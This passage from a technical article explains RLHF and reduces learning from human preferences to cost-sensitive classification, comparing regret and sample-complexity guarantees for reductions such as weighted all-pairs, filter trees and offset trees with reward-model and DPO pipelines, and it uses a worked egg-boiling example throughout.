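# Learning from human preferences by reduction to cost-sensitive classification: methods, guarantees and comparison with reward-model pipelines

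## Preference data, the reward-model pipeline and the meaning of efficiency

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. It descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Its best-known use is in language models, where people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

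Developers usually start by fitting a reward model, a function that gives each answer a numerical score, to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. Supervised learning is simpler, because a program only has to fit a fixed set of labelled examples, so researchers have looked for ways to replace some or all of this procedure with it. One candidate is cost-sensitive classification, in which a program chooses one option for each input and the cost of each option depends on the input. A reduction solves one learning problem by solving another, with a bound that relates performance on the two. There is a family of reductions from RLHF to cost-sensitive classification, rather than a single standard algorithm. Some are exact under stated assumptions, some are approximate, and some convert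 only part of the problem, so a guarantee for one need not hold for another.

### One prompt and three answers

Suppose someone asks a language model how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. That request is the prompt, $x$. Assume the model can give only three responses, though a real one could give vastly more.

| Response $y$ | Text | Probability before preference training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
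| A | "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | "About ten minutes." | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | "It depends how you like it." | 0.5 | 0 |

A policy $\pi$ gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ measures how good a response is. Nobody observes $r^*$ in a real project, and the numbers here are invented. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt is the difference in their true rewards. Here, the gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between A and C.

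Developers observe comparisons, each consisting of one prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa with a caveat about its information being dated. The labeller chose the second answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, explains that comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. He adds that the chosen answer is better only relative to the alternative shown. If answers A, B and C run from best to worst, a labeller who sees only B and C will probably pick B, and the record will not include A.

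The label also records which response the labeller preferred, but not by how much. Lambert notes that some early projects asked labellers to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. This discards information that could help assign each mistake its own cost.

### From reward gaps to probabilities

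People disagree about answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A theory of comparisons therefore needs a rule for how often the better response wins. The link function $\Phi$ supplies it by turning a reward gap into the probability that one response beats the other. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, require that $\Phi$ increase with the gap and that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one. A straight line will do if all gaps lie between −1 and 1: $\Phi(z) = (z+1)/2$. Far more common is the logistic curve $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and this choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

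$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))}}$$

$y_1 \succ y_2$ means the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The gap between A and B is 1, so the labeller prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368 \approx 0.73$. The gap between A and C is 2, so the labeller prefers A to C with probability about 0.88.

Two labellers who judge A against B independently would agree about 61% of the time. The InstructGPT agreement rate would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.6 if every pair of responses had the same gap, though the gap surely varies between pairs.

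The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

Noise in the labels is useful because it gives information about the size of the difference in reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which labellers always pick the higher reward, however small the difference. One policy earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the average reward but loses nine comparisons in ten, because the labels don't show how much higher one reward is than the other.

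### The two-stage pipeline

Write $y_w$ for the winning response in a comparison and $y_l$ for the losing one. Given $n$ comparisons, the reward-modelling stage looks for the function $\hat r$ that makes the observed labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

In practice, $\hat r$ is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. If only that layer is trained, fitting $\hat r$ is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues show. So this half of the pipeline is already supervised learning.

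The policy stage then maximises the fitted score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over prompts and the inner one is over the policy's own responses. During training, $r$ is the fitted $\hat r$, but theorists evaluate the result using the true $r^*$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard reasons for the penalty, which are that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it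 learned from and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which most of the later theory uses:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ for each prompt. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

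For the egg prompt with $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards, the unscaled weights are $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.5$. They sum to 2.79, so the probabilities become 0.53 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.18 for C. The vague answer, C, keeps about a third of its former probability.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. Developers approximate the optimum with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

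### Regret and sample complexity

The value of a policy is its expected true reward. Its policy regret is how far that value falls short of the best policy's. Many papers put the penalised objective $J_\beta$ in place of plain reward, and the two yardsticks can disagree badly. For the egg prompt, with $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | Expected reward | Regret in plain reward | KL from reference | Regret in penalised objective |
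|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Penalised optimum $\pi_\beta$ | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Always answer A | 2.00 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Always giving the best answer is perfect by the plain measure but worse than not training by the penalised measure. The last column also equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from each policy to $\pi_\beta$, by the algebra above. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for multi-step tasks.

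Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices for regret at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky draw of data. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. They show that a suitably cautious method reaches plain regret of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ from $n$ comparisons if the data have good coverage, meaning that they represent the responses a good policy would give. Solving for $n$ gives a sample complexity of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the 4,096 features that Liu and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this is about 410,000 comparisons times a constant that the rate does not specify.

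The number of samples needed depends on the objective used to measure regret. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures regret on the penalised objective and shows that a number of samples of order $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, whereas the classical lower bounds without a penalty are of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ tenfold then takes ten times the data instead of a hundred times. Part of this saving comes from the penalised objective, which is an easier target, rather than from the algorithm. The paper's bound for learning from live comparisons also carries a factor $e^{1/\beta}$, for rewards between 0 and 1, which grows as the penalty weakens, from under 3 when $\beta = 1$ to about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

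Papers on live learning often report cumulative regret instead, which adds up the shortfall of every policy tried during training. Unlike the regret of the final policy, it counts the poor responses the learner gives before training ends.

### Four things called efficiency

The literature calls a method efficient if it needs few human labels, few sampled responses or little computation, or if its needs grow slowly with the size of the model class (the set of functions or policies it chooses from).

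By efficiency, people usually mean using fewer labels, because labels cost money. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars. Labels are harder to count than they seem. Wu and Sun describe InstructGPT as having used only 30,000 instances of human feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues report 33,000 reward-model prompts, with labellers ranking between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so the total is between 200,000 and 1.2 million. Those comparisons are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

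Sampled responses should be counted separately from labels, because a learner can generate many responses without showing them to anyone. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sample sixteen responses to a prompt and request a label only for the pair about which their reward model is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they match a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. By a rough count from the paper's description, their procedure generates 32 responses per label and the conventional one generates four, for totals of about 640,000 and 800,000. Their procedure therefore uses more responses per label but not obviously more in total, though it also has to train an ensemble of a hundred small networks to estimate the uncertainty. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of people, so the saving in human labour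 is still a conjecture.

The counts are easier to separate in tasks with many steps. Xu and colleagues count comparisons separately from exploration steps because comparisons are usually more expensive. For a task of $H$ steps with a simulator, their bound on exploration steps is $H$ times their bound on comparisons.

An algorithm can require too much computation to be practical even when both of those are small. Wu and Sun observe that several earlier algorithms had good regret bounds but were computationally intractable, even for problems small enough to write out as a table of situations and actions.

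The size of the model class affects how many labels the learner needs to tell the candidates apart, rather than being a resource itself, and it typically enters through a logarithm. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) bounds penalised regret by a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/n$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Going from a million candidates to a trillion therefore roughly doubles the labels required. The constant includes the factor $128\,e^{4R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. In the egg example, with $R_{\max} = 2$, this factor is about 1.5 million. Exponentials of this kind arise because the logistic curve is flat at its ends, so once one response almost always wins, further labels give little information about the size of the gap in reward. Such a bound shows how the number of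 labels needed grows, but it is not a guide to how many to buy.

A theorem about learning from comparisons bounds the number of labels, and the bound depends partly on the size of the class (or the number of features). Unless stated otherwise, it doesn't count computation, and it usually doesn't count unlabelled samples either. Zhu and colleagues analyse a policy that picks the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and Wu and colleagues recompute the exact optimal policy after every round. Their theorems don't count the computation these steps require, and neither step can be done exactly with a language model.

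### Why replace the pipeline

Most of the practical difficulties arise in the policy stage. The training data change with the policy because PPO must keep generating new responses, and developers must keep several large models running at once. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure complex and often unstable. Optimizing the policy for high scores also leads it to responses that the reward model overrates. A supervised problem has a fixed dataset and a fixed loss, and developers can measure the error on held-out examples. Much of the appeal of direct preference optimization (DPO) is that it turns policy training into such a problem by fitting the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Theorists also have an interest in reducing RLHF to classification, because classification has a mature theory and a sound reduction would extend its guarantees to RLHF.

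Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the two-stage design lets developers test a reward model in isolation and lets the policy keep learning from episodes nobody has labelled, as InstructGPT did with its 31,000 prompts.

Preference data also lack the costs that standard cost-sensitive classification requires for every option, such as 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C in the egg prompt. A comparison between B and C provides one noisy bit about which is better, but no information about A or about how much worse C is than B.

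## Cost-sensitive classification and what a reduction proves

Suppose for now that somebody could supply the missing costs. Choosing a response would then be a problem of cost-sensitive classification. Each example consists of an input $x$ and a list of costs $c = (c_1,\dots,c_K)$, one for each of $K$ options. A policy $\pi$ sees only $x$, picks one option and pays its cost. Its expected cost and its regret are

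$$\ell(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{\pi(x)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \ell(\pi) - \min_{\pi'}\ell(\pi')$$

where the average is over examples and the minimum is over every possible function from inputs to options.

For the egg prompt, the costs 0, 1 and 2 measure how far each response's reward falls short of A's. The reference policy's average cost is 1.3, which equals its regret in plain reward. No fixed cost per response can reproduce the penalised objective $J_\beta$, because its KL penalty depends on the whole distribution over responses. The theorems below therefore concern plain reward.

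Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005) point out in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* that cost-sensitive classification can express any supervised task with a finite set of options and a bounded loss. Ordinary multiclass classification is the special case where the right option costs 0 and every other option costs 1. Ignoring differences in cost between the wrong options can lead to bad choices. Langford and Beygelzimer (2005), in *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, give the example of a driver choosing between several routes that are usually quick but occasionally very slow, and one that is never the quickest and never slow. A program that learns to predict the quickest route will never choose the steady one, even if that route has the lowest expected travel time.

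### Two options

With two options, cost-sensitive classification is the same thing as binary classification with weights. On any one example, the policy either picks the cheaper option or overpays by the difference:

$$c_{\pi(x)} - \min(c_1,c_2) = |c_1-c_2|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\pi \text{ picks the dearer option}\}$$

The term $\min(c_1,c_2)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the expected cost is the same as minimising the number of mistakes, each weighted by $|c_1-c_2|$.

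The regret follows by averaging over the costs first. Let $\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[c_1-c_2 \mid x]$ be the expected cost difference on input $x$. The best policy $\pi^*$ picks option 1 when $\Delta(x)$ is negative and option 2 when it is positive. A policy that agrees with $\pi^*$ on $x$ loses nothing there, and one that disagrees loses $|\Delta(x)|$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta(x)|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x)\neq\pi^*(x)\}\,\big]$$

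Suppose there are a hundred equally likely prompts. One policy chooses wrongly on nine of them, where the difference is 0.1 each time, so its regret is $9 \times 0.1/100 = 0.009$. Another policy chooses wrongly on only one prompt, but the difference there is 2, so its regret is $2/100 = 0.02$, more than twice as high.

Statisticians use the same identity to decide which patients should get a treatment. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2020) relies on the fact that minimising the weighted misclassification rate is equivalent to minimising expected regret, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) uses this equivalence to learn treatment rules directly. The identity is exact and holds for every policy, but it requires the cost difference, which preference labels don't record.

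### Solving one problem with a solver for another

A reduction treats the solver for the other problem as a black box, called an oracle. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues require the loss on the original task to be at most $g(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the oracle's loss on the problems that the reduction creates and $g$ is a continuous, non-decreasing function with $g(0)=0$. A perfect oracle therefore gives a perfect solution, and an oracle with small errors causes only limited loss on the original task.

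Costing, the simplest reduction, turns weighted examples into unweighted ones. For each example, it draws a random number between 0 and some value above the largest weight, and keeps the example only if its weight exceeds the draw. An example with weight 2 is therefore kept twenty times as often as one with weight 0.1. If a classifier has error rate $\epsilon$ on the kept examples, its weighted loss is at most $\epsilon$ times the average weight. Together with the two-option identity, this turns a choice between two responses with known costs into plain binary classification.

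Guarantees of this type hold for any distribution of examples, and the proofs don't assume that the examples are independent. However, the guarantees don't specify how many labels the binary classifier needs to reach a given $\epsilon$. Langford and Beygelzimer warn that attempts to interpret their results in terms of sample complexity will fail, because the theorems only relate performance on one problem to performance on another.

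### Weighted all-pairs, step by step

Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues extend the two-option case to $K$ options with a reduction called weighted all-pairs. Training turns each cost-sensitive example into one binary example for every pair of options. The label records which of the two options is cheaper. The obvious weight would be the difference in cost, but the reduction uses $|v_i - v_j|$ instead, where

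$$v_i = \int_0^{c_i}\frac{1}{L(t)}\,dt$$

and $L(t)$ is the number of options that cost at most $t$. (The cheapest option must cost 0, which a shift of all the costs can arrange.) To choose an option for a new input, the policy runs the classifier on every pair and picks the option with the most wins.

For the egg prompt, only A has cost at most $t$ when $t$ is between 0 and 1, so $L(t)=1$. When $t$ is between 1 and 2, both A and B have cost at most $t$, so $L(t)=2$. This gives $v_A = 0$, $v_B = 1$ and $v_C = 1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$.

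| Pair | Cheaper option | Cost difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | A | 2 | 1.5 |
| B and C | B | 1 | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 3, as do the three costs. Confusing B with C counts half as much as confusing A with B, although the cost difference is the same, because the order of two inferior options matters less.

Suppose the classifier gets only A against B wrong. B wins twice, so the policy picks B and incurs a cost of 1. The mistake carries 1 of the total weight of 3, so $\epsilon = 1/3$. If the classifier instead gets only A against C wrong, each response wins once, and the mistake carries a weight of 1.5, so $\epsilon = 1.5/3 = 0.5$. If the tie-break is unlucky, the policy picks C and incurs a cost of 2.

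The theorem is that the policy's expected cost is at most $2\epsilon Z$, where $Z$ is the expected total cost of all the options. The bound is 2 in the first case above, where the actual cost is 1, and 3 in the second, where the actual cost is 2.

The proof works out how many matches must go wrong for a bad option to win. Suppose the winner has cost $c_i$, and for any level $t$ below $c_i$, let $L(t)$ be the number of options with cost at most $t$. A counting argument shows that in at least $L(t)/2$ matches between one of these options and an option above the level, the higher-cost option must have won. Each such mistake contributes $1/L(t)$ to the weighted error at level $t$, so together they contribute at least $\tfrac12$. Adding this up over all levels from 0 to $c_i$ gives a weighted error of at least $c_i/2$, so the cost is at most twice the weighted error. The same sum over all matches,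 right and wrong, gives a total weight equal to the sum of the costs, which is where $Z$ comes from. The paper also shows that no other choice of weights could reduce the factor of 2 to less than one half.

The method performed unevenly in experiments that used boosted naive Bayes as the binary learner on seven public datasets with artificial costs. The version that trains one classifier for all pairs had the lowest cost of the four methods on five datasets and the highest on the other two. Training a separate classifier for each pair gave steadier results.

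### Why noisy labels defeat an error bound

The bound $2\epsilon Z$ is useful only if some classifier can make $\epsilon$ small, and with human preferences that is often impossible. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from a population's preferences, so even a perfect model of the population will disagree with many individual labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled comparisons without help from a language model matched the original human labels on 81% of uncontroversial pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Some of the noise comes from the labelling process rather than from differences in taste. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the rate at which three experts did not disagree from 0.63 to 0.75.

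Estimates of the label error rate vary widely across datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that a label-checking program flagged about 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all human-annotated preference datasets. A true error rate of 48% would make the labels barely better than coin flips, so the program is probably flagging many pairs where the responses are merely close in quality or people disagree about which is better.

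Disagreement among labellers can make the bound worse than the expected cost of guessing. Suppose the egg prompt has only answers A and B, and each labeller has a cost of 0 for the answer they prefer and 1 for the other. With a reward gap of 1, 73% of labellers prefer A. The best possible classifier always picks A and is wrong 27% of the time. The costs sum to 1, so weighted all-pairs guarantees an expected cost of at most $2 \times 0.27 \times 1 = 0.54$, while flipping a coin has an expected cost of 0.5.

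The solution is to bound the policy's regret in terms of the classifier's regret. A classifier's regret, written $\rho$, is its error rate (or weighted loss) minus the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Always picking A has an error rate of 0.27 but zero regret, so the bound correctly gives zero regret for the policy too.

Some natural reductions have an error bound but no useful regret bound. One of them, one-against-all, trains a separate classifier for each of $K$ options to predict whether that option is the right one. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) shows how it fails under noise. If three options are right with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each is more likely wrong than right, so the best binary classifiers all answer "no" and the policy has to guess at random. It is then wrong two thirds of the time, while always choosing the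 first option would be wrong only 60% of the time. The error bound for one-against-all is $(K-1)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average binary error. Here $\epsilon$ is $1/3$, so the bound is $2/3$, which holds but doesn't rule out the failure. A reduction is consistent if optimal classifiers always lead to an optimal policy, so one-against-all is inconsistent.

### Regret bounds for more than two options

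Langford and Beygelzimer obtain consistency by having the classifier estimate costs indirectly. Their reduction, sensitive error-correcting output codes, takes many subsets of the options. For each subset and each fraction $t$, a binary classifier predicts whether the subset accounts for at least a fraction $t$ of the total cost. Mistakes weigh more the further the subset's true share is from $t$. Averaging the predictions over $t$ gives the subset's expected share of the cost, and averaging over subsets isolates each option's share. The policy then picks the option with the smallest share. The policy's regret is at most $4\sqrt{\rho Z}$. Because of the square root, cutting the binary regret a hundredfold improves the bound only tenfold. With $Z=3$, a binary regret of 0.0001 allows a policy regret of 0.07.

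Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009), in *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, avoid the square root. They start from a filter tree, a knockout tournament between the options. A classifier decides each match. It trains only on the pairings that earlier rounds produce, with each example weighted by the difference in cost between the two options. Each match is a two-option problem, so by the identity above a wrong result loses exactly the difference in expected cost between the two contestants. The regret of the tournament's winner is at most the sum of these losses. For costs between 0 and 1, this leads to a policy regret of at most $K\rho/2$.

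In a single knockout, one wrong result can eliminate the best option. The error-correcting version runs several knockouts side by side, then a weighted final between their winners. With about $4\ln K$ knockouts for $K$ options, the regret is at most $5.5\rho$, regardless of $K$. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* proves this only for the multiclass case, where one option is right and the rest are equally wrong, and remarks that weighting would extend the result to general costs. It also proves that no deterministic reduction from three or more classes to binary classification can guarantee regret below $2\rho$.

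All these methods need the cost of every option during training, but in many settings the learner sees the result of only one choice. For instance, a website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) handles this case with a method that is easiest to explain with two options and rewards between 0 and 1. If the chosen option earns more than ½, the learner records a vote for it, and if it earns less, a vote for the other option. The vote's weight is the reward's distance from ½ divided by the probability of having made that choice. If the choice was made by coin flip, a reward of 0.9 becomes a vote for the chosen option with weight 0.8, and a reward of 0.2 becomes a vote for the other with weight 0.6.

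With two options, the policy regret is then at most the binary regret $\rho$. A knockout tree extends the method to $K$ options with a bound of $(K-1)\rho$, and no reduction to binary classification can do better. The proof uses $K$ equally likely inputs, each with a different rewarding option, and a learner that tries options at random and so sees a reward only once in $K$ attempts. A classifier that has learned nothing useful can fit all the unrewarded attempts perfectly, so its regret is at most $1/K$, but the policy built from it misses the reward in $(K-1)/K$ of cases.

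The table gives each bound for three options, with the egg costs rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1 (so $Z=1.5$) and $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ both set to 0.01. The tournament row is for the case where only one option is right.

| Reduction | What the learner sees | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted all-pairs | Every cost | Cost at most $2\epsilon Z$ | 0.03 |
| Sensitive output codes | Every cost | Regret at most $4\sqrt{\rho Z}$ | 0.49 |
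| Filter tree | Every cost | Regret at most $K\rho/2$ | 0.015 |
| Error-correcting tournament | The right option | Regret at most $5.5\rho$ | 0.055 |
| Offset tree | One payoff | Regret at most $(K-1)\rho$ | 0.02 |

The methods can't be ranked by these values, because each reduction creates a different binary problem and 0.01 may be much harder to reach on some than on others. Langford and Beygelzimer acknowledge that telling random subsets of options apart may be harder than telling one option from the rest.

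Preference data match none of the rows in the table. A comparison involves two options but gives no payoff for either, and the offset tree needs the payoff of one. Learning from comparisons as they arrive is called the contextual dueling bandit problem, which has its own reductions.

### When the options are all possible texts

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ texts of exactly 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$. If each text is an option, the offset tree's bound falls below 1 only when the binary regret is below $10^{-470}$. The filter tree's bound is no better. Bounds that use $Z$, which is small when most options have low costs, don't help either. Almost all strings of 100 tokens are gibberish and should have costs close to the maximum, so $Z$ is roughly as large as $K$.

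The tournament bound of $5.5\rho$ doesn't contain $K$, but it assumes that each prompt has one right answer and requires a structure with on the order of $K\log K$ matches, which nobody can build for $10^{470}$ texts.

Writing the text one token at a time leaves only 50,000 options at each step, but the bound is still too large to be useful. Beygelzimer and Langford note that the straightforward extension of their method to $T$ steps replaces $K-1$ with $K^T$, which is again the number of possible texts. Reductions for many-step tasks need further assumptions to avoid this factor.

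One remedy is to sample a short list of candidates from the reference policy. With sixteen candidates, weighted all-pairs has 120 pairs to compare and the offset tree's factor is 15. The classifier has to take the text of the candidates as input, since "candidate 3" is a different text for each prompt, but the theorems allow this. They bound regret only relative to the best candidate on the list. For the egg prompt, answer A has probability 0.2 under the reference policy, so a list of sixteen samples omits it about 3% of the time. If the best response to some harder prompt has a probability of one in a million, the list will almost always omit it, and then even a perfect classifier can't select it.

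The other way is to limit the policies instead of the responses. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues describe reductions that rely on an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes a dataset and returns the lowest-cost member of a chosen class of policies. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the class $\Pi$ is finite, a standard concentration argument shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the lowest average cost on $n$ independent examples has regret at most

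$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

compared with the best policy in $\Pi$. For a million policies, 10,000 prompts and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.06, and for a trillion policies it is about 0.08. The number of possible responses doesn't appear anywhere.

The bound is weaker than it looks because it measures regret against the best policy in the class, which may itself be poor, whereas the reductions above compare with the best possible function. It also assumes that the learner can look up the cost of whatever response each policy would give. If the learner sees the cost of only one randomly chosen response per prompt, it must divide that cost by the probability of choosing that response. This probability is $1/K$ when all responses are equally likely, so the bound depends on $K$ again. The oracle is also an idealisation that supervised learning algorithms usually only approximate.

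### Estimating the costs and choosing the lowest

Another approach to cost-sensitive classification is to fit a function $f(x,i)$ that predicts the expected cost of each option, then pick the option with the lowest prediction. The reward-model pipeline resembles this approach, which is regression rather than classification. It tolerates noisy costs well, because predicting the average cost minimises the expected squared error.

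Let $\bar c_i(x)$ be the true expected cost of option $i$, and suppose the policy picks $a$ when the best option is $a^*$. It must have predicted $f(x,a) \le f(x,a^*)$, so

$$\bar c_a - \bar c_{a^*} \;\le\; \big(\bar c_a - f(x,a)\big) + \big(f(x,a^*) - \bar c_{a^*}\big)$$

The regret on $x$ is at most the sum of two prediction errors. In the worst case, the predictions for both options are halfway between their true costs. If A costs 0 and B costs 1, predicting 0.5 for each gives a squared error of only 0.25 per option, but breaking the tie in favor of B gives a regret of 1. Beygelzimer and Langford derive a regret bound of $\sqrt{2K\rho_{\text{sq}}}$ from this, where $\rho_{\text{sq}}$ is the excess squared error averaged over options, and show that it is tight.

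The evidence on whether regression works better than classification is mixed. In Beygelzimer and Langford's tests, where only one payoff per example was visible, the offset tree, a classification method, had a lower error rate than all four regression variants on 11 of 13 datasets. On fully labeled images of handwritten digits, Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues found that regression beat classification at every training-set size, but their classification method was one-against-all, which is inconsistent.

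Unlike the reductions to binary classification, regression comes with sample sizes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true expected cost function belongs to a finite class $\mathcal{F}$, a condition known as realizability. Let $B = K\ln(K|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$, and let $V^*$ be the expected cost of the best policy, with costs between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, the regret bounds are

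$$\text{squared loss: } \sqrt{B} \qquad\qquad \text{log loss: } \sqrt{V^* B} + B$$

The log loss for a prediction $f$ and an observed cost $c$ is $-c\ln f - (1-c)\ln(1-f)$. With three options, a million candidate functions, 100,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for squared loss is about 0.023, and the bound for log loss is about 0.003 if the best policy has an expected cost of 0.01.

The improvement comes from how the two losses treat small costs. Predicting 0.11 when the true average is 0.01 adds 0.01 to the expected squared loss, and so does predicting 0.6 when the true average is 0.5. Under log loss, the first error adds about 0.08 and the second about 0.02. Costs that are nearly always close to zero also vary little, so the learner can estimate them precisely from the data, and log loss pushes it to do so. In *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, Foster and Krishnamurthy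 (2021) discovered this advantage and showed that squared loss can't match it in general.

Wang and colleagues go further by fitting the whole distribution of each cost by maximum likelihood. The variance of the costs then replaces $V^*$, which helps when costs are high but predictable. But the class of candidates must contain the true distribution of costs, not just its average.

All three bounds contain $K$ because the proofs sum the prediction error over every option, including those that no sensible policy would choose. For free text, they are as uninformative as the bounds for trees. A useful bound must depend only on errors on responses that the competing policies give, and this requires data that cover those responses.

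Preference noise also limits the advantage of log loss over squared loss. If a response costs 1 whenever a labeller prefers the alternative, then always choosing A over B still costs 0.27 on average. The leading term of the log-loss bound is then $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$ times the squared-loss bound, so the rate remains $1/\sqrt{n}$ and only the constant improves. Measuring each response's cost as its shortfall from the best response would make $V^*$ zero, but labellers don't report this shortfall.

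## Reward-model fitting and DPO as classification with equal costs

The standard ways of learning from comparisons, Bradley–Terry reward modelling and DPO, assign the same cost to every wrongly ordered pair, however much the two responses differ. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model is binary classification, since the model predicts which of two responses the labeller preferred. DPO solves the same classification problem but computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities.

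### Classifying pairs

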